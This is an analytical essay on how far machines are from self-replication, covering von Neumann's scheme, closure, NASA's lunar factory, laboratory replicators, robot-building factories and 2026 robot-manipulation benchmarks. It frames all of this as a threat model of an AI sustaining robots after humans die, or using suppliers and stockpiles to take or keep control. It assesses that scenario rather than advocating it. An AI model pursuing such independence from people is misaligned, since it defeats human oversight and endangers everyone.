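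The main objection is that the robots would wear out first. In the debate with Cotra, Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn down. An AI could send such a robot for repair today, but after everyone had died, another robot would have to repair it. One critic of the scavenging idea also expects each generation of scrap-built robots to be less reliable and precise than the last, and the work of building them to wear out the originals.

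The robot population keeps growing only if each robot builds, on average, more than one working replacement before it breaks. If the first robot builds two copies in its lifetime, but each generation builds 30 per cent fewer per robot than the one before, the copies build an average of 1.4 each. The next generation builds 0.98 each, and the population starts to shrink. To prevent this, the AI would have to improve its robots' quality at least as fast as the use of scrap reduced it.

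The robots also need processors to control them. If each robot required 10,000 data centre processors to move in real time, a million salvaged processors could control only 100 robots. If 9 per cent of the processors were lost each year, the remainder could control only 62 robots after five years. If one processor per robot were enough, the original million could control a million robots. A participant in the discussion thought that the chips in a self-driving car would be roughly sufficient for one robot. In that case, abandoned cars could supply controllers as well as parts, and wear on the robots' joints and hands would become a problem before a shortage of chips did.

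## What counts as self-replication, and how near have machines come to it?

A robot that builds another robot from wrecked cars does only the last part of the work, because it finds the motors, wiring and chips ready-made. Almost every machine that people have called self-replicating has also relied on ready-made parts. The logic of copying has been well understood since the 1940s, but supplying the parts without such help is still an unsolved problem.

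### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could float in a reservoir of simple parts and assemble them into other machines exactly like itself. In a lecture published as von Neumann (1951), *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he answered that it could, and described what it would need:

- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives
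- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
- a description, which is a set of instructions stored in physical form, like a punched tape.

The machine then copies itself in five steps:

1. Someone writes a description of the constructor, copier and controller together, and inserts it into the machine.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
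3. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
4. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine.
5. The controller releases the new machine, which now has everything the original had and can begin at step 2.

If *D* stands for the three working parts and *d* for their description, one round is

*D + d → (D + d) + (D + d)*

None of the working parts can self-replicate alone. A constructor given its own description can build a second constructor, but the second has no description to follow, so it cannot build a third. A copier can duplicate descriptions but cannot build another copier.

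Von Neumann's machine uses the same description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore has to cover only the working parts. This answers an old objection that a machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

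Another objection is that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars that could not make an assembly line. Von Neumann argued that above a certain minimum level of complexity, a machine can make others as complex as itself, or more so, because the extra complexity comes from the description. He accepted that the objection was probably true of simpler machines.

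Living cells work in much the same way. In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) matches the constructor to protein-building ribosomes, the copier to the enzyme RNA polymerase, and the description to the genetic code.

A page can be photocopied a thousand times without reproducing itself, because the photocopier does the work. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes distinguishing this kind of copying from self-reproduction by altering or removing parts of the object. A true self-reproducer's offspring inherit changes to its instructions but not to its machinery, because the parent builds their machinery afresh from the instructions. Removing the parent's machinery stops the copying.

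A robot that builds copies of itself from scrap can have a bent arm without passing the defect on, provided it still works accurately enough to follow its instructions. Each generation is worse than the last only when the robots building it are too worn, or the materials too poor, to meet the original specification.

### Parts that came free

Von Neumann's floating machine has an arm and a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and if it is the wrong one, throws it back and tries another. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, point out that this machine is surrounded by all the ready-made parts it needs, and that those parts are already fairly advanced.

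Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. In the NASA team's example, a robot finds another robot that is complete except for a fuse and inserts the fuse. The first robot has produced a duplicate of itself, but only in an uninteresting sense. At the other extreme, specifying the position of every atom would obscure the problem with detail.

He later gave a rigorous proof, using an imaginary grid of squares instead of a machine with an arm. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. A pattern on the grid can compute, build any passive pattern and copy itself. Building here means changing the states of squares, so the pattern never has to mine, melt, lift or grind anything.

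Lano's simulation is closer to a physical device. Six kinds of small machine, made from five kinds of block, sort blocks, copy a tape and build structures from the instructions on it. The simulation shows that mechanical parts could carry out von Neumann's scheme, but a real machine would not have its almost unlimited supply of blocks, its unbreakable joints or its freedom from gravity and drag.

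Assuming that joints never break is especially generous for a machine that has to run without people. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked about computers that could replace their own damaged parts and keep working. Von Neumann saw no obstacle in principle, but he noted that industrial materials mostly don't restore themselves the way injured tissue tends to. A machine that copies itself therefore also needs a supply of repair parts, which must grow with the number of copies.

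### Matter, energy and information

The NASA team used the word closure for a system's ability to supply its own needs, and divided it into three kinds:

- *Matter closure* means that the system can obtain and shape all the materials and parts it is made of.
- *Energy closure* means that it can generate enough power, in a usable form, to build its copies.
- *Information closure* means that it can direct all the work without outside instructions.

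A system can have some kinds of closure without others. A factory that digs its own ore and runs on its own solar panels, but takes orders from engineers elsewhere, has matter and energy closure without information closure. A very capable AI connected to a few robot arms comes close to having information closure without the other two. Progress in AI contributes most to information closure. It can help with the other two by finding better designs, but people or machines still have to build them.

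*Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that full matter closure requires a factory to make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components. If the factory contains a gear, it needs a machine to cut gears. That machine has a hardened cutter, making the cutter requires a furnace, and the furnace needs a heat-resistant lining. Each addition may bring more parts that nothing in the factory can make.

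Whether this process ever ends depends on how many new parts each part brings with it. Suppose a factory starts with *N* kinds of part, and each kind requires on average *r* further kinds that the factory did not already have. The total is then

*N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r)*

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up with 2,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that it does end, because human industry already makes all the machines it uses. This convincingly shows that a closed set exists, but that set is very large and has people working throughout it. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

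To copy itself, a factory must be able to make every part it contains, in large enough numbers and fast enough, so the NASA team checked all three. A factory with one small lathe might be able to cut every kind of shaft it contains, but the lathe might wear out before it had cut enough of them, or the job might take fifty years.

People usually express closure as a percentage of mass, which makes it easy to misread. If a 50-kilogram robot contains one kilogram of imported electronics, 98 per cent of its mass could come from local sources, but the robot would not work without the other 2 per cent.

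### Degree of self-replication

The roboticist Gregory Chirikjian has proposed a measure that takes account of how advanced the supplied parts are. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, defines it as

*degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a part*

When some parts are much more complex than others, he recommends dividing by the complexity of the most complex part. A robot that joins four identical modules into a copy of itself scores 4, however sophisticated the modules are. A robot that assembled 10,000 equally simple pieces would score 10,000. Systems that start from raw materials score highest.

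By this measure, Chirikjian estimates that a bacterium might score in the millions if we count amino acids and other small molecules as its parts. He puts the physical replicators that people have built at tens or hundreds. He thinks the gap could close if a machine could scoop up sand and other raw materials and cast or print its own parts.

A ready-made microprocessor keeps the score low because it already contains most of the system's complexity. Suppose a robot assembles its copy from 1,000 simple parts with a complexity of 1 each, and one control chip with a complexity of 100,000. The total complexity is 101,000, so the degree of self-replication is 101,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1.01. That is barely higher than the score of the robot with the fuse, even though this robot assembles 1,000 simple parts. If it could also make the chip from simple parts, its score would be 101,000.

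The result depends on how we measure complexity. Chirikjian suggests several ways, including counting pieces, adding up the energy or effort needed to make something, and measuring the length of the computer program that would produce it. These can give very different numbers, and he does not choose one, so the measure is more useful for identifying what kind of help a machine gets than for ranking two similar machines.

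It also leaves out how neatly the parts are arranged, which Chirikjian measures separately using entropy, a measure of disorder. Picking parts from a precise grid is much easier than finding them in a jumbled bowl. Symmetrical parts are also easier to fit. A plain cube fits a cubic hole in any of 24 orientations, but a cube with a plug on one face may fit in only one.

Chirikjian doesn't regard a low score as a failure. He recommends sending chips, lasers and some chemicals to a space factory as "vitamins", light but essential supplies that the factory cannot make. Relying on them makes the factory easier to build and lets people stop the copying by withholding them.

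### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design a complete self-replicating factory is still a NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath. In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara planned a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon, spread out into a disc 120 metres across, and make more factories from lunar soil. The plan allowed one year to set up the seed and another for it to produce its own mass in new machinery.

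Mining robots would strip the soil around the factory and carry it to chemical plants, which would separate out the useful elements. Other machines would cast, cut and finish parts, and robots would assemble them. Paving robots would melt the soil into slabs to extend the floor, and a roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts. The factory would also make goods for people, which makes it what *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls a maker-replicator.

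Later authors often repeat the team's main figures of 100 tonnes and one year, but these were assumptions, not calculations from a complete list of parts and the time needed to make each one. Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, many of the subsystems looked hard to shrink further, and earlier studies and a former head of NASA had used similar figures. It chose one year for similar reasons.

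The team calculated how much soil the factory would need, which depended mostly on how many chemical elements the machines contained. A factory built from the 84 elements used across American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. The figure fell to 1,631 kilograms with 28 elements and to 45 kilograms with 18.

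In all three cases, the factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Most of the digging would be for the last few per cent. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent of the factory's mass as vitamins. Candidates included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

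According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's lunar factory design aimed at complete closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. It included a 7-tonne chip plant that would run on about 20 kilowatts. This is the least believable part of the design today, because one of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's entire factory. A lunar factory could use much simpler chips, as could an AI trying to survive on Earth. But simple chips might not be able to run the software that makes the factory independent, in which case improving matter closure would reduce information closure.

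The team considered self-replicating machines credible in theory and engineering and recommended starting on a small laboratory demonstration, but more than four decades later nobody has built the factory.

### A factory that makes 96 per cent of itself

The most quoted closure figure for lunar factories, 90 to 96 per cent, comes from earlier studies of factories that made useful products in space without copying themselves. It still helps show what almost complete closure would mean.

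Take a 100-tonne factory that makes 96 per cent of its own mass. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. If the number of factories keeps doubling, the imports double too:

| Doublings | Factories | New copies built | Total imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 tonnes |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 124 tonnes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 4,092 tonnes |

The last doubling alone takes 2,048 tonnes, half of the imports. Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut imports to one tonne per copy, but the same 4,100 tonnes would then last for only twelve doublings instead of ten.

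The imports would also be the hardest things to make. The factory could make its own steel beams, so the 4 tonnes would be mainly chips, bearings and instruments. By the tenth doubling, the factories would need a large outside industry that made little besides these parts.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI has suppliers. Imports are a problem on the Moon because launches are expensive, but on Earth 4 tonnes would fit on a lorry. An AI with working suppliers and the money to pay them could expand its robot population for years without complete closure. If the suppliers died or refused to deliver, the AI would have only its stockpile. A stockpile of 400 tonnes of vitamins would be enough to build another 100 factories, assuming that none of the parts were needed for repairs. After that, growth would stop, and the number of working factories would fall as their electronics failed.

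Partial closure may be enough to help an AI take or keep control, but not for it to survive indefinitely without people.

### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

A factory does not need to be able to copy itself at first. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, the NASA scientists Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues (2016) argue for landing a smaller set of machines on the Moon that cannot copy themselves, and letting each generation build a more capable one. Clark recently brought new attention to the idea in *Import AI 480*, presenting it as a cheaper way to start an industry there than most people would expect.

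The first set of machines has a mass of about 7.7 tonnes. It includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that assemble and maintain the rest. People on Earth control the robots remotely. Lunar industry then passes through six generations, with an extra step after the second:

| Generation | New abilities | Electronics |
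|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Machines arrive complete from Earth |
| 2 | The same products in greater quantity | Boxes of electronics from Earth |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers and some chemicals | Simplest components made locally |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | Circuit boards made locally, chips imported |
| 4 | Advanced materials | Locally built lithography machines, using imported chips |
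| 5 | Large-scale production | Chips made locally |
| 6 | All necessary materials | Everything made locally |

The second generation of machines is worse than the first because the early refineries produce what Metzger and colleagues call "mongrel alloys", and the new machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough. Quality then improves, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 per cent in the third generation to 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent. They compare this to starting with the technology of the 1700s and passing through the 1800s and 1900s in a few decades. Progress could be faster than it was the first time because people on Earth already know how the technology works.

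The model has two main versions. If manufacturing is slow, people land 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years and end up with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. At full speed, they land 41 tonnes and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry and up to 100,000 humanoids.

Partial closure is therefore cheap at first but becomes expensive. When Metzger and colleagues ran the model without local chip production, the mass of imports grew exponentially, and within a few decades chips alone became too expensive to launch. They concluded that lunar industry would need its own lithography machines fairly soon. They also claim that the 1980 design did not attempt full closure, which contradicts Freitas and Merkle's account. Both groups think a lunar industry should be able to make its own chips, but Metzger and colleagues would delay the chip plant until the rest of the industry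 could support it.

Clark estimates that landing the 12 to 41 tonnes with SpaceX's Starship rocket would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices. The machines do not exist yet, and the paper leaves out the cost of developing them and of paying people to operate them remotely.

The model's results are sensitive to printer speed. The main version assumes that each printer produces 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while the commercial printers the authors looked at managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, a generation might take as long as ten years instead of two, giving the machines much more time to break. The authors expected to solve this by printing moulds and casting the parts.

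The robots are a greater uncertainty. Metzger and colleagues predict that after another couple of decades of progress, making lithography machines on the Moon will be no harder for robots than making them on Earth is for people. This assumes that much of the tacit knowledge problem will be solved. They expected robots to reach the level of a mouse, able to learn tasks from simple rewards, by 2030, and the level of a monkey by 2040. Clark points out that AI has progressed much faster than that, and puts today's AI at about monkey level and approaching human level. This progress helps with information closure, but it does not establish that robots have the dexterity to align a mirror.

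An AI on Earth could follow the same strategy from a much better starting point. It would not have to begin with 1700s technology or pay for rockets, because mines, refineries and chip factories already exist. Its robots could take over the jobs in them one at a time while people did the rest. Metzger and colleagues also divide the work in their plan, with specialised sites supplying one another as companies do. They avoid the word "self-replicator" because no single set of machines has to contain everything.

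### What laboratories have copied

People have built physical replicators since at least the late 1950s, when the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks that joined into copies of a starting pair when shaken, and the chemist Homer Jacobson used model railway carriages that assembled a second train on a siding. Both depended on parts that their inventors had designed to fit together, as have most physical replicators since.

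| System | What it produced | From what parts | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular cubes (2005) | A second robot with four cubes | Finished cubes with motors and processors | Made the cubes and supplied them one by one |
| RepRap printers (from 2008) | Plastic parts for another printer | Plastic filament | Bought the other parts and assembled the printer |
| Xenobots (2021) | New clusters of swimming cells | Loose living frog cells | Prepared the cells and provided fresh dishes |
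| Robot Metabolism (2025) | Larger and repaired robots | Finished bars with motors, batteries and magnets | Made the bars and set up the experiments |

Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University built the cubes and described them in Nature. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal and grip its neighbours with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them into another tower, which helped to complete itself. This took about two and a half minutes. The copy could then make further copies, so this was a kind of replication. But the robot assembled only four parts, all identical and each with its own processor, so its degree of self-replication was 4.

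Unlike the cubes, which assembled a robot from ready-made cubes, RepRap machines could make parts but not assemble them. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project to design a 3D printer that could print as much of itself as possible. In 2008, a RepRap machine printed the plastic parts for a second one, which then printed parts for a third. Early models could make about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, metal rods and circuit boards, and put everything together by hand.

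Counting parts also overstates how close RepRap came to self-replication, because the printed plastic brackets were among the easiest components to make and the electronics were the hardest. Chirikjian recommends dividing by the complexity of the most complicated part, which would give RepRap a score not much above 1. The printers still spread widely, because plenty of people were happy to buy the missing parts and do the assembly. They are a small example of machines multiplying through human labour with almost no closure.

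Researchers designed xenobots on a computer and built them from the cells of frog embryos. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that xenobots could neither replicate nor evolve. Later that year, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that moving clusters of cells could sweep loose cells into piles, and that large enough piles developed into new moving clusters. The process usually stopped after one or two rounds, but a body shape the researchers found with the help of AI extended it to as many as four.

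Of the four systems, only xenobots have parts that can repair themselves and make more of themselves, because those parts are living cells with their own constructors, copiers and descriptions. In the new kind of copying, the xenobots pushed cells together, and the cells did the more complicated work. The experiment shows that replication can be fairly simple when the parts are alive, but it provides little evidence about how hard replication would be for a machine with motors and chips.

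In the most recent experiment, from Columbia University, robots grew and repaired themselves rather than really replicating. In *Robot Metabolism*, Philippe Martin Wyder and colleagues used bars that could lengthen, shorten and attach to one another with magnets. The bars crawled together into flat shapes and then into a tetrahedron. One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. Robots could also shed a faulty bar and attach another.

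Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the NASA design, distinguish growth, repair and replication. A growing machine adds to its own mass, a repairing one replaces its own parts, and a replicating one makes a complete copy of itself. Robot Metabolism demonstrated mainly growth and repair. For an AI without human help, repair could matter more than replication at first, because each robot kept working is one fewer to build. But the Columbia robots repaired themselves with finished bars, and nothing in the experiment could make new bars.

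Nobody has yet demonstrated a machine, or a set of machines, that makes all its own parts from raw materials and assembles them into a working copy without people. Laboratory experiments have succeeded at separate stages, mostly in conditions chosen to make those stages easy. They give no reason to think the whole sequence is impossible, but little evidence about how long it would take to achieve.

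### Factories where robots make robots

Companies have been advertising robot-built robots for more than 45 years. In 1980, according to Freitas and Zachary, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where industrial robots would make other industrial robots "virtually without human intervention". The plant was to employ 100 supervisors. Within five years, FANUC expected it to have 200 workers and produce $300 million of output a year, with less than a tenth of the usual workforce.

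An even more ambitious Japanese government study from the 1970s envisaged a factory that would make some 2,000 different parts with a crew of 10 instead of about 750 workers. The factory would eventually be able to expand, diagnose its own faults and reproduce itself.

By the early 2000s, FANUC was reporting that its robots could build about 50 robots a day and run unattended for up to a month. Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that factories in which robots build other robots still belonged to science fiction. The two claims are compatible, because FANUC had automated a large part of the production of a standard product, while Gershenson and Čejková were thinking of factories like those in the film *I, Robot*. A plant that runs unattended for a month still needs people to stock it beforehand, repair it afterwards and make the things it does not make itself.

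FANUC is closer to closure than a company that only assembles robots, because it makes its own motors and control units, but it depends on other companies for chips and many materials.

The recent excitement is mostly about humanoids. In September 2026, robots at the Liuzhou plant of UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, were unstacking goods, loading pallets, feeding machines and carrying things alongside human staff. This work is useful, but it is mostly moving objects between the places where the robots are built, rather than building them.

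Doubrovinski's test for self-reproduction can also be applied informally to a factory. UBTECH's robots help make robots at the Liuzhou plant, but the process doesn't yet depend on them. If UBTECH removed them, people could carry the boxes and the plant would probably keep making robots. Production would probably stop if it removed the people instead.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker that also develops humanoids, promotes an automated production line. Such a line may remove more human labour than a few humanoids carrying boxes, since fixed machinery is often faster and more reliable at repetitive work, but it may also be less flexible. A machine built to install one joint cannot repair the machine next to it, so a closed system would also need general-purpose robots or specialised repair machines.

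In 2025, the American company Figure announced a factory that could initially make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said that its robots would help build more of them. Elon Musk has similar hopes for Tesla's Optimus. In both plans, robots would do some of the assembly. Neither company needs to replace all its workers to make a profit, and a robot that does the easiest tenth of the jobs could be worth buying long before any robot can do the hardest tenth. Total shipments of humanoids, which the next section covers, are therefore a poor measure of progress toward closure.

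Assembly is also only a small part of making a robot. An electric motor needs copper wire, insulation, steel and usually strong permanent magnets. The magnets need rare-earth metals, which someone has to mine, separate from very similar elements, refine, press into shape and magnetise. Bearings need hard steel balls, ground so precisely that they all share the load. Chips need the supply chain that would be hardest for an AI to replace. Being able to assemble these components into an arm does not make a robot able to produce them, and it usually lacks the equipment to do so.

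As a made-up example, suppose that building one humanoid robot takes 400 hours of human work, from mining the ore to packing the finished machine, and that 40 of those hours go to final assembly. If robots took over all the assembly, the company could truthfully advertise robots built by robots, but each one would still take 360 hours of human work. Increasing output a thousandfold would require about a thousand times as much of that work, unless automation also spread to the suppliers.

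Machines already do some of the work of making other machines. They draw wire, grind bearings and place components on circuit boards with few people present. But a machine that grinds bearings also contains bearings, motors and chips, and people usually install, adjust and repair it. For robots to reproduce without human labor, they would have to take over those jobs in the factories that make the components and the machine tools, and in the mines and refineries that supply them.

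## What can robots do today without human help?

To install, adjust or repair a factory machine, a robot would have to plug in cables, fit small parts and follow a long plan, often in a cramped space and on a type of machine it had never handled. As of late 2026, robots do only parts of this work. They are much better at driving, flying and carrying. They are also getting better at handling objects, so quickly that test results from last winter already look out of date.

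### Epoch's survey of 14 tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, assesses robots on five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three that mostly involve navigation. It counts only robots that sense their surroundings, make decisions and act without a person in control. Most factory robots don't qualify, because they repeat a fixed sequence of movements or follow a human operator.

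For each task, Rivière and Denain looked at whichever robot performed best, whatever its shape. They asked how often it succeeded, how its speed compared with a person's, what it cost, and whether it showed transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. They then gave the task one of five grades:

- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
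- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or under restrictions.
- *Production deployment*: companies use robots for the task commercially, and it pays.

Robots did best at navigation. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without trouble, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example of robot navigation. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 of them making some 450,000 trips a week, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People off-site could still step in when necessary. Manipulation (handling objects) was reliable only for simple tasks in places people had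 arranged to suit the robot. Few demonstrations showed skills transferring to other tasks or places, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that they do.

These are the results for the tasks most similar to assembly and upkeep:

| Task | Grade | Best results | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% success, close to human speed | Moving freely around the site |
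| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% for an hour, four times slower than a person | Other kinds of package |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% with four rigid connectors, 27 seconds each | Working inside a cramped case |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | About 52% on a set of tasks that included a key, five times slower than a person with the key | New keys and locks |
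| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | Holding one type of plank in position | Screws, brackets, tools, a full plan |

Most of this evidence comes from companies, which choose what to publish. Even so, a few results are more encouraging than the grades suggest. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs, and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. But every battery pack reaches the robot in the same position, with its sockets exposed.

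A demonstration can hide a robot's limits. A robot from the American company Physical Intelligence put a key into a lock and turned it, but it lined the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. Google DeepMind's shoelace robot had a similar weakness. After 2,000 training demonstrations, it could lace a shoe in an easy position 70 per cent of the time. With the shoe and laces in a messier arrangement, it succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, even after 3,000.

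A repair robot has to transfer its skills to new situations because machines break in different ways and places, whereas a robot on a production line handles the same thing repeatedly. Rivière and Denain mention a view that manufacturers have already given repetitive handwork to specialised machines, so better robot hands would add little. If that is right, an AI without people would need dexterity most for maintaining the machines that make parts, and less for making the parts themselves.

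Mining is more automated than most of the AI production chain. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless haul trucks, many at remote sites, and the trucks run around the clock with minimal oversight. But hauling ore is a navigation task. Mines still need people for manual work such as replacing a burst tyre or clearing a rock from the crusher, which is why Lee expects an AI to need a person at every mine.

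### What has changed since February

In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. The company's own test results, reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, were uneven. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in in only 36 per cent. It tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent of attempts and picked things up from the floor in 46 per cent. The light bulb results are a bad sign for maintenance work, because a robot that removes a part but can't fit its replacement leaves the equipment in a worse state.

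DeepMind announced a successor less than four months later in Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Compared with an earlier model, it raised the success rate from zero to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug, and from zero to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It also worked 20 to 30 per cent faster.

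In a trial of the new model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96 per cent success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. If 4 per cent of the brackets went wrong, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would leave 20 for somebody else to fix. That could be good enough for a car factory with staff nearby, but not for one that runs without staff.

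Figure has also moved its humanoids on to longer jobs. Its Helix 02 system can tidy a living room on its own, squeezing between furniture, according to Superhuman AI. Figure's video shows that the job is possible, but one successful run doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

### Language models with arms and legs

The bigger surprise of the autumn was that general-purpose language models became good at controlling robots, even though nobody had built them mainly for robotics. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, the model had painted a remarkably good copy.

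Later tests were more systematic. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, on ten household and industrial tasks. It gets five practice episodes per task and can keep only the notes and code it writes during them. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

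The new scenes test a limited kind of transfer, the ability that Rivière and Denain rarely found in February. The models get only five attempts to learn from, whereas DeepMind's shoelace robot needed thousands of demonstrations. But a simulated humanoid's joints never wear out, and simulated objects behave more predictably than real ones.

Results on real robots are improving fast. In a test by the robotics company XDOF, two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

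The robot-testing firm Playground found the same acceleration across several benchmarks (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time took a year to rise from 17 to 25 per cent, then rose to 43 per cent in three months. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August, but then improved sharply. Playground calculates that if this pace holds, the top system will be able to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. However, three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

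Language models seem to be better at deciding what to do than at doing it. RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, compared four language models with software designed for robots. The language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but the best specialised system beat all four at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

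Anthropic found that a specialised controller does worse when a language model supervises it than it does on its own. Earlier language models lost most of the controller's value, while the best current ones preserve most of it. The strongest language models do help with tasks that the controller can't do alone, and repairs would include many such tasks.

*Project Fetch*, an Anthropic experiment with a robot dog, shows the same gap between planning and movement. In August 2025, two teams of employees with no robotics expertise tried to connect to the dog's sensors, program its movements and get it to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In the second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. It took under ten minutes on the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without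 it.

But Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball, in position to knock it home, then controlled the push badly. People using a handheld controller had managed it after some practice, by watching the ball drift and adjusting the next nudge. Setting up industrial machinery involves the kind of programming that Opus 4.7 did quickly, and that programming may soon need few people. Much repair work consists of correcting movements as they happen, which is harder.

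### Do robots fail at 88 per cent of household tasks?

The best-known statistic against optimism about robots is that they fail at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the figure from the AI Index, whose highlights report that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of "real household tasks".

BEHAVIOR-1K is a computer simulation of household jobs that people said in surveys they would like a robot to do. In a 2025 competition, the winning team's software completed 12.4 per cent of the tasks in full. Counting partly finished tasks, it met about 26 per cent of the goals. These figures describe the best software in one contest, before the language models of autumn 2026 existed, and they aren't specifically about humanoids.

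Stanford HAI contrasts this result with an 89.4 per cent success rate on another benchmark, RLBench, and presents the difference as one between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. But both benchmarks are simulations, and task length alone could explain the gap. RLBench tasks are short, such as stacking a few items, while BEHAVIOR-1K tasks are long. A robot that got each short step right 89.4 per cent of the time would complete 19 steps in a row only 12 per cent of the time.

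### How errors add up, and how robots recover

If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is

*pⁿ*

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would complete the job 90 per cent of the time. Replacing a pump can easily take 100 steps, so a robot that seems reliable in a short video could still fail to complete most repairs of that length.

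That calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can notice a mistake and try again. If it recovers from a share *r* of its errors, the chance of finishing becomes

*(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ*

| Success per step | 100 steps, no recovery | 100 steps, recovering from 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
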